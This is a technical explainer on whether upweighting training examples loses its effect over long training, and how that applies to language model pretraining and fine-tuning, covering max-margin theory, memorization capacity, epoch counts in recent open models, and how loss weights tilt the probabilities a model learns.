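# Does the vanishing effect of loss reweighting apply to large language model pretraining and fine-tuning?

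## What is the vanishing reweighting effect, and what does it require?

In supervised learning, a model adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions match the labels on its training examples. The usual loss counts every example equally. Upweighting, a standard way to improve a model's performance on something rare, multiplies the loss of some examples by a factor above one so that their gradients count for more. In the vanishing reweighting effect, this influence fades as training continues. If a neural network has enough capacity to fit every training example and trains for long enough, it ends up making nearly the same decisions whatever weights the loss contained.

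The evidence for the effect comes mostly from small classifiers trained for many passes over a fixed dataset. Developers instead pretrain large language models largely in a single pass over text that no model can predict perfectly, then fine-tune them, often for several passes, on small sets of instructions, safety examples or preferences. Whether the effect of upweighting lasts in either stage depends on which conditions behind the original result still hold.

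### Weights when a model must make errors

A classifier with two classes computes a score for each input, and the sign of the score decides the class. The margin m of a training example is how far the score of the correct answer exceeds that of its best rival, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. Cross-entropy loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For two classes it equals log(1 + exp(−m)). With a weight wᵢ on example i, the loss over n examples becomes

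L = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)).

The classical case for such weights is strong. When a model will face a different distribution from the one it was trained on, each training example can be weighted by its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. This gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on the new distribution, as Byrd and Lipton (2019) recall in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* For rare classes, the common method weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) note in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that, with unlimited data, this method optimizes balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally regardless of its size.

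When a model cannot fit every label, the weights affect how the error is divided among the examples. For example, a model might be unable to distinguish ten messages, nine labeled "harmless" and one labeled "harmful". It must give all ten the same probability p of being harmful, so it cannot get every label right. The unweighted loss is lowest at p = 1/10. If the harmful message has weight w and the others have weight 1, the loss is lowest at p = w/(w + 9), which is 1/2 for w = 9 and 3/4 for w = 27.

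Now suppose the harmful message contains a word that the others lack. The model can then fit all ten labels, leaving no error to divide among the messages. Such data are separable, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters gets every training label right. Training reaches interpolation when it drives the loss on every example toward its lowest possible value, and a model with the capacity to do this on its training set is overparameterized.

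Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, compared the two cases on a dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, which a straight line cannot separate. After 10,000 epochs (full passes over the data), a linear classifier with a 10:1 weighting still misclassified points of the lighter class in order to classify more points of the heavier class correctly. A small neural network, which can draw a curved boundary, separated the crescents completely, and its final state did not depend on the weights.

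That second result depends on both separability and how gradient descent behaves after it has fitted the data. Many different boundaries separate the same points, so the loss weights could in principle still determine which one the network learns, but under gradient descent they mostly do not.

### How the influence fades

Once an example has a large positive margin, its cross-entropy loss is very close to exp(−m). This exponential tail gives a weight a simple meaning:

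w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)).

Multiplying the loss by w therefore has the same effect as subtracting log w from the margin. For a weight of 256, the subtraction is about 5.5 throughout training. The margins keep growing, because a model that already classifies everything correctly can always lower its loss further by scaling up its scores, so the fixed subtraction matters less and less.

The simplest case, with one harmful message at x = 1 on a line and one harmless message at x = −1, has an exact solution. The score is ax + b, and positive scores mean "harmful". The harmful message has a weight of 10, the loss is exponential, and training starts from a = b = 0. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the harmful message has margin log(1 + 20t) at time t and the harmless message has margin log(1 + 2t). The boundary between the two classes moves as follows.

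| Training time t | Margin, harmful (weight 10) | Margin, harmless (weight 1) | Position of boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | −0.47 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.0 | −0.27 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 5.3 | −0.18 |
| 10,000 | 12.2 | 9.9 | −0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8 | 14.5 | −0.07 |

Without the weight, the boundary stays at 0 throughout training. The weight moves it toward the harmless side, so at t = 10 the model labels a new message at x = −0.2 as harmful. By t = 100, the model labels the same message as harmless, as it would have without the weight. The gap between the two margins has settled at log 10, about 2.3, and stays there while the margins keep growing. The boundary's position depends on the ratio of the gap to the margins, so the boundary moves back toward 0 as that ratio shrinks.

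Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general version for linear classifiers without weights. On separable data, with a loss that has an exponential tail, gradient descent produces parameters of the form

θ(t) = θ̂ · log t + ρ(t).

Here θ̂ is the max-margin solution, the shortest parameter vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Equivalently, its direction makes the smallest margin as large as possible relative to the overall size of the parameters. For almost every dataset, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded while the first term grows, so the direction of θ(t) tends to the direction of θ̂. The direction of a linear classifier's parameters alone determines its decisions. Soudry and colleagues also proved a version for many classes with the cross-entropy loss, which language models use to predict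 the next token.

This happens because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. As the parameters grow, examples far from the boundary contribute almost nothing compared with the closest ones. An example with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20. A weight of 256 on the farther example cannot make up the difference, and the ratio keeps growing as training continues. The locations of the closest examples, known as support vectors, eventually determine the boundary. The weights affect the parameters only through the bounded remainder ρ(t), where they appear as the log w shift from the worked example.

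Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a shorter argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times in the dataset. The copies lie at the same point as the original, so they don't change the maximum-margin separator, and the unweighted theorem applies to the enlarged dataset. They attribute the vanishing effect to the exponential tail of the loss function rather than to overparameterization itself, and with a heavier-tailed loss the weights still have an effect.

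For arbitrary positive weights, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied the proof. Take weights between 1/M and M, and let γ* be the largest achievable margin. Up to a constant factor, the distance between the direction of the weighted classifier and the max-margin direction is at most

(log n + D + M) / (γ* · log t),

where D measures how far the normalized weights are from the share that each support vector has in the max-margin solution. The weights appear in the numerator and training time in the denominator. Good weights can therefore speed up the approach, and bad ones delay it, but the destination is the same. It is a slow approach, because log t grows slowly. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and between epochs 400 and 4,000 its training loss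 fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 while the norm of its last layer's parameters grew by only about a third.

Less has been proved about neural networks with several layers, which are harder to analyze. Xu and colleagues considered networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their parameters, with a penalty on parameter size that shrinks toward zero. They proved that the normalized margin reaches the best possible value whatever the loss weights. This result concerns only the size of the margin, which a nonlinear network may attain in several quite different ways. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) explains that, for an idealized kind of network, positive weights leave the max-margin problem unchanged but alter the path of training and may affect which solution the network reaches. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient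 Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended margin maximization to a broad class of networks, including some with the residual connections that modern architectures use. Their proof covers the unweighted loss and applies only after training has reached a very low loss.

The separator that training approaches also depends on the optimizer. Most large models train with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, and Soudry and colleagues observed that Adam does not converge to the same separator as plain gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) analyzes a version of Adam that uses the full dataset at each step. With a small stability constant (a number added to avoid division by zero), this version first nearly maximizes a margin that measures parameter size by the largest coordinate, and approaches the Euclidean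 max-margin solution only much later. Both targets depend on where the examples lie. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that when Adam uses one example per step, the separator it approaches depends on the batching scheme and the dataset. Neither analysis includes example weights, which may have some lasting effect through Adam's rescaling.

Margins also do not grow forever on a real computer. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports where they stop in small networks that learn modular addition. With Adam's default stability constant of 10⁻⁸, the predicted ceiling is a margin of about 18.4, and ordinary cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic reaches a precision limit slightly earlier, near 16.6. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters, can also hold margins down. A shift of 5.5 is a sizeable fraction of 18, so the shift argument alone predicts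 that the influence of extreme weights will be much reduced in practice but not necessarily negligible, and experiments are needed to measure how much remains.

### The effect in trained networks

Byrd and Lipton ran the experiments that made the effect widely known, two years before Xu and colleagues proved it for weighted losses. Their main test used the cat and dog classes of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images each. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs with plain stochastic gradient descent, using class weights from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs, and repeated each setting with nine random initializations. They then measured the fraction of test images that each network labeled as dogs.

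Early in training, the weights had a large effect on this fraction, but the effect shrank over successive epochs. By the end, the fraction showed no clear relation to the weights, either on cats and dogs or on images from the other eight classes, which were not in the training data. For a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random initialization. The figure for the weighted models is slightly inflated because each of their labels was a majority vote over nine runs. Even so, changing the weights by a factor of tens of thousands seems to have affected the final labels no more than changing the random seed.

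A clear photograph of a cat or dog has one correct label, so the ideal classifier is the same under any weighting, which could explain why the weights had little effect. Byrd and Lipton tested this explanation by flipping the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. This made the underlying classes inseparable, so even an ideal classifier would make some errors. But the network could still memorize the finite sample, including the flipped labels, and the weights again had little effect on its final predictions. The effect therefore depends on whether the model fits its training sample, not on whether the task is free of noise. This matters for text, where the same context usually has several reasonable continuations.

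L2 regularization, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, restored part of the loss weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. This difference fits the max-margin account because L2 regularization stops the parameters from growing, whereas dropout doesn't directly limit their size. Byrd and Lipton point out that the L2 result is awkward for practitioners, because the strength of the weighting then depends on a regularization coefficient chosen for other reasons.

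Batch normalization, which rescales the activations inside a network, is a less well understood exception. In a deeper residual network that used it, the loss weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, and the effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalization. They could not identify the mechanism, since the parameters in the normalized network's final layer had still grown large.

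Byrd and Lipton also saw the weights' influence fade with Adam, on images of cars and trucks, and in BERT after fine-tuning on a paraphrase task. Vo repeated the cat-and-dog experiment on a smaller scale, with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 and three runs per setting, and found that the predictions of the differently weighted networks had converged by about epoch 230. In that replication, L2 regularization restored some of the weights' influence when the classes were balanced, but made no difference when one class was rare, which is when people most often want the weights to have an effect.

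### Squared loss and the strength of regularization

The effect of the weights can also fade without growing margins. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for the squared loss, which has a finite minimum. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is the paper's name for ordinary unweighted training.) In a linear model with more parameters than training examples and linearly independent inputs, meaning that no input is a weighted sum of the others, each gradient step moves the parameters by some combination of the input vectors. The weights change the proportions in that combination but not the set of points the model can reach. Exactly one of those points fits every label, so if the training error goes to zero, the model must arrive there whatever the weights were.

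The argument also covers weights that change during training, as in group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) and other popular methods that raise the weights of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the result on six images of handwritten digits, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Unweighted training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved that weighted and unweighted training lead to nearly the same predictions on any test input for sufficiently wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, they showed that the max-margin result holds for the same broad family of weighting schemes.

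Their theorems on regularization are the most relevant to practice. With an L2 penalty, the best parameters do depend on the weights, but only to the extent that the penalty prevents the model from fitting its training labels. Suppose a model with a single parameter θ fits one label y with weight q and penalty strength μ. The minimum is at θ = qy/(q + μ). Without a penalty, this equals y for every weight. With μ = 0.01, raising the weight from 1 to 10 moves the minimum only from 0.990y to 0.999y. With μ = 1, it moves from 0.50y to 0.91y, but at the lower weight the model misses its training label by a wide margin.

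Zhai and colleagues proved that the same holds for wide networks. If a regularized, reweighted network still brings its training loss below a small value ε, its predictions differ from those of an unregularized, unweighted network by at most on the order of √ε. For classification, they showed that such a network gives the same label as the max-margin solution of its linear approximation, except on inputs close to the decision boundary. In their six-image experiment, the three methods still converged to the same parameters with μ = 0.1. They did not with μ = 10, but the training loss no longer reached zero either. Regularization therefore does not restore the effect of the weights if it is too mild to lower training performance. These proofs assume linear models or extremely wide networks, trained without early stopping, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that practical networks may not meet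 these conditions.

### The premises

Each version of the argument relies on the model training repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. Gradient descent approaches a separator determined by that finite dataset, and the loss weights lose their influence over many further passes through the same data. By contrast, a model that sees each example about once does not return to examples it has already fitted to increase their margins.

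The second requirement is that the model fits the training data perfectly or almost perfectly. When examples conflict and the model cannot tell them apart, the weights still affect what it learns. Xu and colleagues proved this for linear models on partly separable data, where the weights have no lasting effect on the separable part but do determine the solution on the rest. The effect of upweighting could therefore fade for some of what a model learns and persist for the rest.

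Training must also continue well after the network fits its training data. Byrd and Lipton found that predictions began to converge only long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy, and before then the weights can affect predictions substantially. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four digit classes, two with 100 examples and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network separated the two rare classes from each other only at about step 183, whereas with weights it had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. In their simplified model of this, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, and the weights change only how soon the network learns the rare classes, so stopping early preserves some of the benefit of weighting.

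Finally, the vanishing effect requires that the parameters not be constrained so strongly that the model stops fitting its training data. A strong L2 penalty constrains them this much, and early stopping acts similarly by ending the growth of the margins. The theorems of Zhai and colleagues show that the effect persists under a mild penalty that leaves training performance intact, and it also persisted under dropout in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

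## Does pretraining ever fit its data closely enough for the effect to appear?

Pretraining does not fit most of its data closely enough for the effect to appear. A large language model sees most of its text only once or a few times and has too few parameters to memorize it all, and much of the text would be unpredictable even to a perfect model. But some text is an exception, and developers now repeat their best sources on purpose, so how closely the model fits its data varies widely within a single corpus.

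### Why single-pass training has no fixed set to fit

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. In single-pass training, every step uses a batch of text that is new to the model. Let θₜ be the parameters before step t, xₜ the batch for that step, and ℓ the average loss on a batch. The parameters θₜ depend only on earlier batches. If the batches are independent samples from the whole distribution of text, then

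E[∇ℓ(θₜ; xₜ)] = ∇L(θₜ),

where L is the population loss, the expected loss over that distribution. Each step is therefore a noisy step of gradient descent on the population loss. The classifiers in the previous section instead descended the loss on a fixed sample, which they could eventually drive to nearly zero.

The loss on a new batch, measured before the update, is also an unbiased estimate of the loss on held-out text. A gap between training and held-out loss can appear only when developers measure the loss on text that the model has already trained on, as they do in a second pass. By then the parameters depend on that text, so the loss on it tends to be lower than on new text, and further passes can widen the gap.

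Loss weights still have an effect in a single pass, because they change the population loss that training reduces. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them to change what a model learned from a fixed mixture of text.

### The loss floor

Suppose that the words "She ordered a cup of" continue with "tea" 60% of the time, "coffee" 30% and "cocoa" 10%. A model minimizes its average cross-entropy loss by giving exactly these probabilities, and the loss is then 0.90 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or 1.3 bits. In general,

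population loss = entropy of the continuation + divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones.

A perfect model has a divergence of zero, but no model can reduce the entropy. The loss floor is this entropy averaged over all contexts.

The floor also limits the margins. In the example, the loss is lowest when the score for "tea" exceeds the score for "coffee" by log(0.6/0.3), about 0.69. Scaling up the scores further raises the loss. A model that gave "tea" 98% and the other two words 1% each would have a loss of 1.85 nats, about twice the minimum. The margins therefore stop growing, unlike on separable data, and the loss weights keep their influence.

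Even a little noise is enough to stop that growth. Li, Zhang and colleagues analyzed a two-class linear classifier with Gaussian inputs, in which random noise flips a small fraction ρ of the labels. They proved that the lowest achievable population loss shrinks in proportion to √ρ, so reducing the noise by a factor of 100 lowers that loss by only a factor of 10.

Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size, data or compute, usually include the floor as a constant. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such fit, made while developing the open-weight model Beam. The formula is L = aCᵇ + c, where C is the training compute, b is negative and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant is extrapolated, so it may also include limits of the architecture or the training method, but the entropy of text would lead one to expect a value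 above zero.

The floor does not apply to the loss on a finite training corpus. Long passages rarely repeat by chance, so nearly every long context in the corpus has just one continuation. A large enough model could in principle learn all of these continuations and bring its training loss close to zero, much as Byrd and Lipton's network memorized images with flipped labels. Whether a language model could do this in practice depends on how much it can store and how often it is trained on each passage.

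### How much of its corpus a model could memorize

*How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated the memorization capacity of GPT-style models by training them on data with no patterns to generalize from, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorization. The models memorized more as the dataset grew, up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The information in a corpus can also be measured in bits. A model only has to memorize what it cannot predict from general patterns, and its loss per token measures how much that is. For a large model on ordinary text, the loss is roughly 2.5 bits, or about 1.7 nats, per token. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens contain about 37.5 trillion bits that the model would have to memorize. This is roughly 1,300 times the approximately 29 billion bits that a model with 8 billion parameters can store.

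If such a model used all its capacity for memorization, it could store about 11.5 billion tokens of ordinary text word for word, or 0.08% of the corpus. Spread evenly over the corpus, the same capacity would lower the average training loss by only 0.002 bits per token, which is a rough upper limit on the average gap between training and held-out loss. The gap should be smaller in practice because the model also needs its parameters for general patterns.

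Both the capacity figure and the model in this example need updating. Other measurements of capacity are lower. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to a different family of transformers and obtained about 0.8 bits per parameter.

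But newer models can have many more parameters per training token. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and Reflection AI pretrained it on 13.7 trillion unique tokens. The table shows the ratio of the information in the data to each model's capacity, counting 2.5 bits of information per token. The top row is a physical limit, since a 16-bit parameter cannot hold more than 16 bits of information.

| Capacity per parameter | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Beam |
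|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (limit of 16-bit storage) | 290 | 4 |
| 3.6 bits | 1,300 | 19 |
| 2 bits | 2,300 | 34 |
| 0.8 bits | 5,900 | 86 |

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Beam could in principle memorize about 5% of its corpus, a far larger share than the 8-billion-parameter model could store. The estimate for Beam is less certain, because Morris and colleagues worked with GPT-style models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their figure may not carry over to a large mixture-of-experts model. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token. If only these active parameters counted, the corpus would exceed Beam's capacity about 400-fold instead of 19-fold.

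Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that estimates of this kind understate capacity because earlier experiments trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They trained small transformers on random facts, such as a made-up capital for a made-up country, and searched for the narrowest model that could recall every fact. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, whereas earlier work had found that the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts.

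This result does not bring pretraining much closer to interpolation. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts, and the models could see each fact up to 40,000 times. The token embedding table, which the logarithmic count leaves out, also grew with the dataset. Even at the 16-bit limit, Beam's corpus would hold about four times as much information as the model could store.

The number of exposures is probably the tighter constraint. Basareh and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and reached only 1 bit with 100 exposures. Pretraining shows a model most passages far fewer times than that.

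### How many passes current models make

Chinchilla, the best-known scaling law for language models, assumes that a model is trained on each token exactly once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that models are often trained for several epochs, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) predicts that this will become more common because training compute is growing faster than the supply of text.

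Recent open models are already trained on much of their data more than once. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining as one epoch of 5.93 trillion tokens, but that epoch contains repeats. The model developers sorted web pages by quality, discarded the worst and included the best up to seven times. They also avoided repeating any domain more than about four to seven times. Beam's training made 1.73 passes over its data on average. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four passes over a single set of high-quality web text.

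| Model | Part of the pretraining data | Unique tokens | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Common Crawl web pages | 8.1 trillion | 0.6 |
| Olmo 3 | Papers from arXiv | 21 billion | 2.4 |
| Olmo 3 | Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 3.0 |
| Olmo 3 | Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 4.5 |
| Beam | English web pages | 5.5 trillion | 1.5 |
| Beam | Science, technology and mathematics | 2.7 trillion | 2.1 |
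| Beam | Code | 3.6 trillion | 2.3 |
| Loopie | High-quality web pages | 570 billion | 4.0 |

The Olmo 3 figures divide the tokens in the final mixture by the tokens available, so a value below 1 means the developers left some of the text out. The average for Olmo 3's web pages also hides wide variation, since the best text appears several times and the worst not at all. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a similar policy of training for several epochs on the best text and the synthetic text, and not at all on the large pools of medium-quality text.

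These reports cover only open models, since the developers of the leading closed models seldom publish such details. They suggest that pretraining is no longer usually limited to a single pass over the data, but the number of passes is still in the single digits. By comparison, Byrd and Lipton trained their image classifiers for 1,000 epochs.

### Whether a few passes are enough to fit the text

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much a model still learns from text it has already seen. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on Common Crawl text for 1 to 16 epochs. For each repeated run, they found how much fresh text would have produced the same held-out loss in a single pass. If U is the number of unique tokens, D the total number of training tokens including repeats, and U_eq this equivalent amount of fresh text, the value of a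 repeated token is

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U).

A value of 1 means that repeated tokens are as useful as new ones, and 0 means that they are worthless.

In a second epoch, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. This is good evidence that a model is still far from fitting its text after a single pass. If it had already fitted the text, its loss and gradients on that text would be close to zero, and a second pass could teach it very little.

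Later epochs were worth less, especially for models with little data for their size. With 5 training tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell to zero or below by eight epochs. With 300 tokens per parameter, it was still about 0.65. Chai and Xiong also measured the cost of repetition, meaning how much higher the held-out loss was than after training on the same amount of fresh text. In bits per byte, this excess was about

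0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (number of epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens.

For Beam, z is about 0.027, which gives an excess of roughly 0.0004 bits per byte. This is a long extrapolation from much smaller models with a different architecture, but the excess would still be minor if it were ten times larger than predicted.

At the other extreme, some runs clearly overfitted. Chai and Xiong could compare some of the runs that repeated data with a single epoch on the same text, and about a quarter of those ended with a higher held-out loss than the single epoch. Nearly all of the runs that did worse had the largest values of z. On a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

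The best number of epochs also depends on the training method. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that, with settings chosen for repeated data, validation loss was lowest after 32 epochs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and after 240 for a 153-million-parameter model. The paper's smallest pool of text had 333 million tokens. By the 3.6-bit estimate, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could memorize more than six times that much text.

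So pretraining on a small corpus can come close to interpolating its data. But overfitting alone does not show that a model has reached interpolation, because held-out loss can start to rise while training loss is still well above zero. The large models in the table above train on far more unique text per parameter than the models in these experiments, and they make fewer passes over it.

### Text that pretraining can fit

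Some tokens are almost certain from their context. "United States of" is nearly always followed by "America", and an opening bracket in code eventually requires a closing one. The lowest achievable loss on such tokens is close to zero, and a model can get near it even in a single pass because new documents repeat the same patterns.

Their margins can therefore grow large. If a continuation has a true probability of 99.99%, its best margin over a single alternative is about 9.2. A weight of 10 on the rare alternative would lower that margin by 2.3, but the model would still rank the same token first. For these tokens, the weights mainly affect how soon the model learns the pattern, as they did for the separable data in the previous section.

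Duplicated passages are different because the model can learn text that would otherwise be hard to predict. A passage of 100 tokens contains about 250 bits at 2.5 bits per token, which about 70 parameters can store. Since a model has ample capacity for any one passage, whether it memorizes the passage depends mostly on how often it sees it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that the amount of training text that models reproduce word for word rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. It rises in the same way with model size and prompt length.

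Raw web data contain many copies. The developers of Olmo 3 cut their filtered web pages from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion by removing exact duplicates, so each page had appeared about three times on average. They then removed near-copies and long repeated passages within documents. Even after Reflection AI had removed exact copies from its web text, removing near-duplicates cut the number of tokens by more than half.

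This cleaning makes accidental memorization less likely but does not eliminate it. For example, the developers of Olmo 3 searched for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, so shorter ones, such as famous quotations and standard legal phrases, could remain in thousands of documents. A model may well fit these almost perfectly even when it nominally makes only one pass over the data.

Sources that developers repeat on purpose fall somewhere in between. The mathematical web pages in Olmo 3's training data contain about 85 billion bits by the same estimate, and the 32-billion-parameter model could store about 115 billion. It could store the whole source only by using most of its capacity on less than 3% of its training tokens. It is unlikely to have done so after four or five passes, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

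A model can also take more passes over a source before overfitting if the text is more predictable. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu et al., 2026) repeated one source up to seven times within a larger mixture of fresh web text. Held-out loss was lowest at about five repetitions for mathematics, and at fewer for Wikipedia, code and medical text. Across the experiments, sources with a lower loss benefited from more repetition, with a correlation of −0.94.

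Li, Gu and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why noisier data tolerates less repetition. With each pass, the model fits more of the true pattern but also more of the noise in its particular sample, and the noisier the data, the sooner the harm outweighs the benefit. Chai and Xiong found instead that results tended to deteriorate faster on more predictable sources, perhaps because they trained on each source separately, whereas Li, Gu and colleagues mixed the repeated text with fresh data. In both studies, held-out loss could start to rise after only a few passes, which gives developers a reason to stop repeating a source long before the model has fitted it completely.

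## What does a weight change when the model cannot fit everything?

A weight can affect an imperfectly fitted model in three ways. It can change which probabilities minimize the loss, and that effect lasts however long training continues. It can direct limited capacity toward some contexts and away from others, which matters less as models grow. It can also make the model learn some text sooner, which matters only if training stops before the model has learned the rest equally well. Which of these effects a developer gets depends mainly on whether the weights distinguish between continuations of the same context or only between contexts.

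### Weights on continuations

Let p(y|x) be the true probability of continuation y after context x, let w(x,y) be its weight, and let q(y|x) be the model's probability. Within one context, the expected weighted loss is

−Σ w(x,y) · p(y|x) · log q(y|x),

summed over all continuations y. Without weights, the loss is lowest when q equals p. With weights, the products w·p take the place of the probabilities, so the loss is lowest when q is proportional to those products:

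q(y|x) ∝ w(x,y) · p(y|x).

This target is a tilted version of the original distribution. With only two possible outcomes, the weights add log(w₁/w₀) to the log-odds. *StateComp* (2026), a paper on training a classifier to decide when an AI agent should compress its history, proves this. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) proves that weights also tilt the target in flow matching, which trains generative models with a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy.

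Suppose 1% of the answers to a certain kind of hard question in a model's training text admit uncertainty. With a weight of 10 on those answers, the target probability of admitting uncertainty is (10 × 0.01) / (10 × 0.01 + 0.99), or about 9.2%. A weight of 99 raises it to 50%. The table shows how the effect depends on how common the behavior was originally.

| Weight | Behavior in 0.01% of continuations | Behavior in 1% | Behavior in 10% |
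|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2.9% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 91% | 99% |

Longer training does not undo this. A weight of 10 adds log 10, about 2.3, to the log-odds, as it does in the separable classifier, but here the margins do not keep growing and outweigh the shift. Training moves the log-odds from −4.6 toward −2.3, a probability of 9.2%, and no further, because moving past that point would raise the weighted loss.

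The effect on the model's output depends on how it generates text. If it samples from its probabilities, a weight of 10 raises the share of answers that express uncertainty from one in a hundred to about one in eleven. If it always produces the most probable continuation, a weight of 10 doesn't change the output, and answers express uncertainty only once the weight exceeds 99.

A tilt also requires the data to contain different continuations for contexts the model cannot tell apart. No weight can raise the probability of a continuation that never occurs, and a continuation that always occurs already has probability 1. If every context in a training set has just one continuation, and the model can tell all the contexts apart, every probability in the sample is 0 or 1 and the weights leave the target unchanged, as they do for the fully fitted classifiers.

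Reweighting shifts the model's probabilities away from how often things actually happen. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) analyzes a 99:1 weighting, under which the best prediction for the heavier class is high unless its true probability is very low. At a true probability of 10%, the best prediction is 92%. This distortion can be reversed when the weight is known. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the formula p = q / (w − (w − 1)q), where q is the model's prediction, w is the weight and p is the corrected probability. With w = 10, the formula turns 9.2% back into 1%. The paper gives it with the caveat that it does not guarantee accurate probabilities from a model fitted to finite data.

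### Weights on contexts when capacity is limited

Weights that depend only on the context work differently, because they multiply the loss on every continuation of that context by the same factor. They can still affect what the model learns if it cannot predict all contexts well at once.

Suppose writers choose "colour" over "color" 90% of the time in British text and 10% of the time in American text, and the corpus contains equal amounts of each. A model too small to tell the two kinds of text apart must use one probability for both, and its loss is lowest at 50%. Weighting British text 9 times as heavily as American text raises the best single probability to 82%, which makes the model more accurate on British text and less accurate on American text. A model that can tell them apart uses 90% for British text and 10% for American text, whatever the weights.

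Statisticians call the smaller model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true conditional distribution everywhere. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) is the classic analysis of using weights to prepare a model for a different mix of inputs. When the model is misspecified and data is plentiful, the best weight for each input is the ratio of its density in the new mix to its density in the training data. Equal weights are best if the model is correctly specified, because unequal weights lead to the same answer with enough data but use the data less efficiently.

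For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between these two extremes. The full density ratio can also be numerically unstable. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes a common remedy, also from Shimodaira, which raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. This makes the estimates more stable but introduces some bias.

Shimodaira's analysis covers models with a fixed set of parameters. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) showed that weights can also matter for more flexible models. They studied kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that ranges from linear models to highly flexible ones. As the sample grows, the fitted function approaches the best approximation to the truth that the method can represent, and the weights determine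 which approximation counts as best. A flexible method can still be misspecified, for instance if it produces only smooth functions and the true function has jumps. If the method can represent the truth exactly, every weighting leads to the same function. Gogolashvili and colleagues argue that overparameterization moves a model closer to representing the truth exactly, which would make context weights matter less in larger models.

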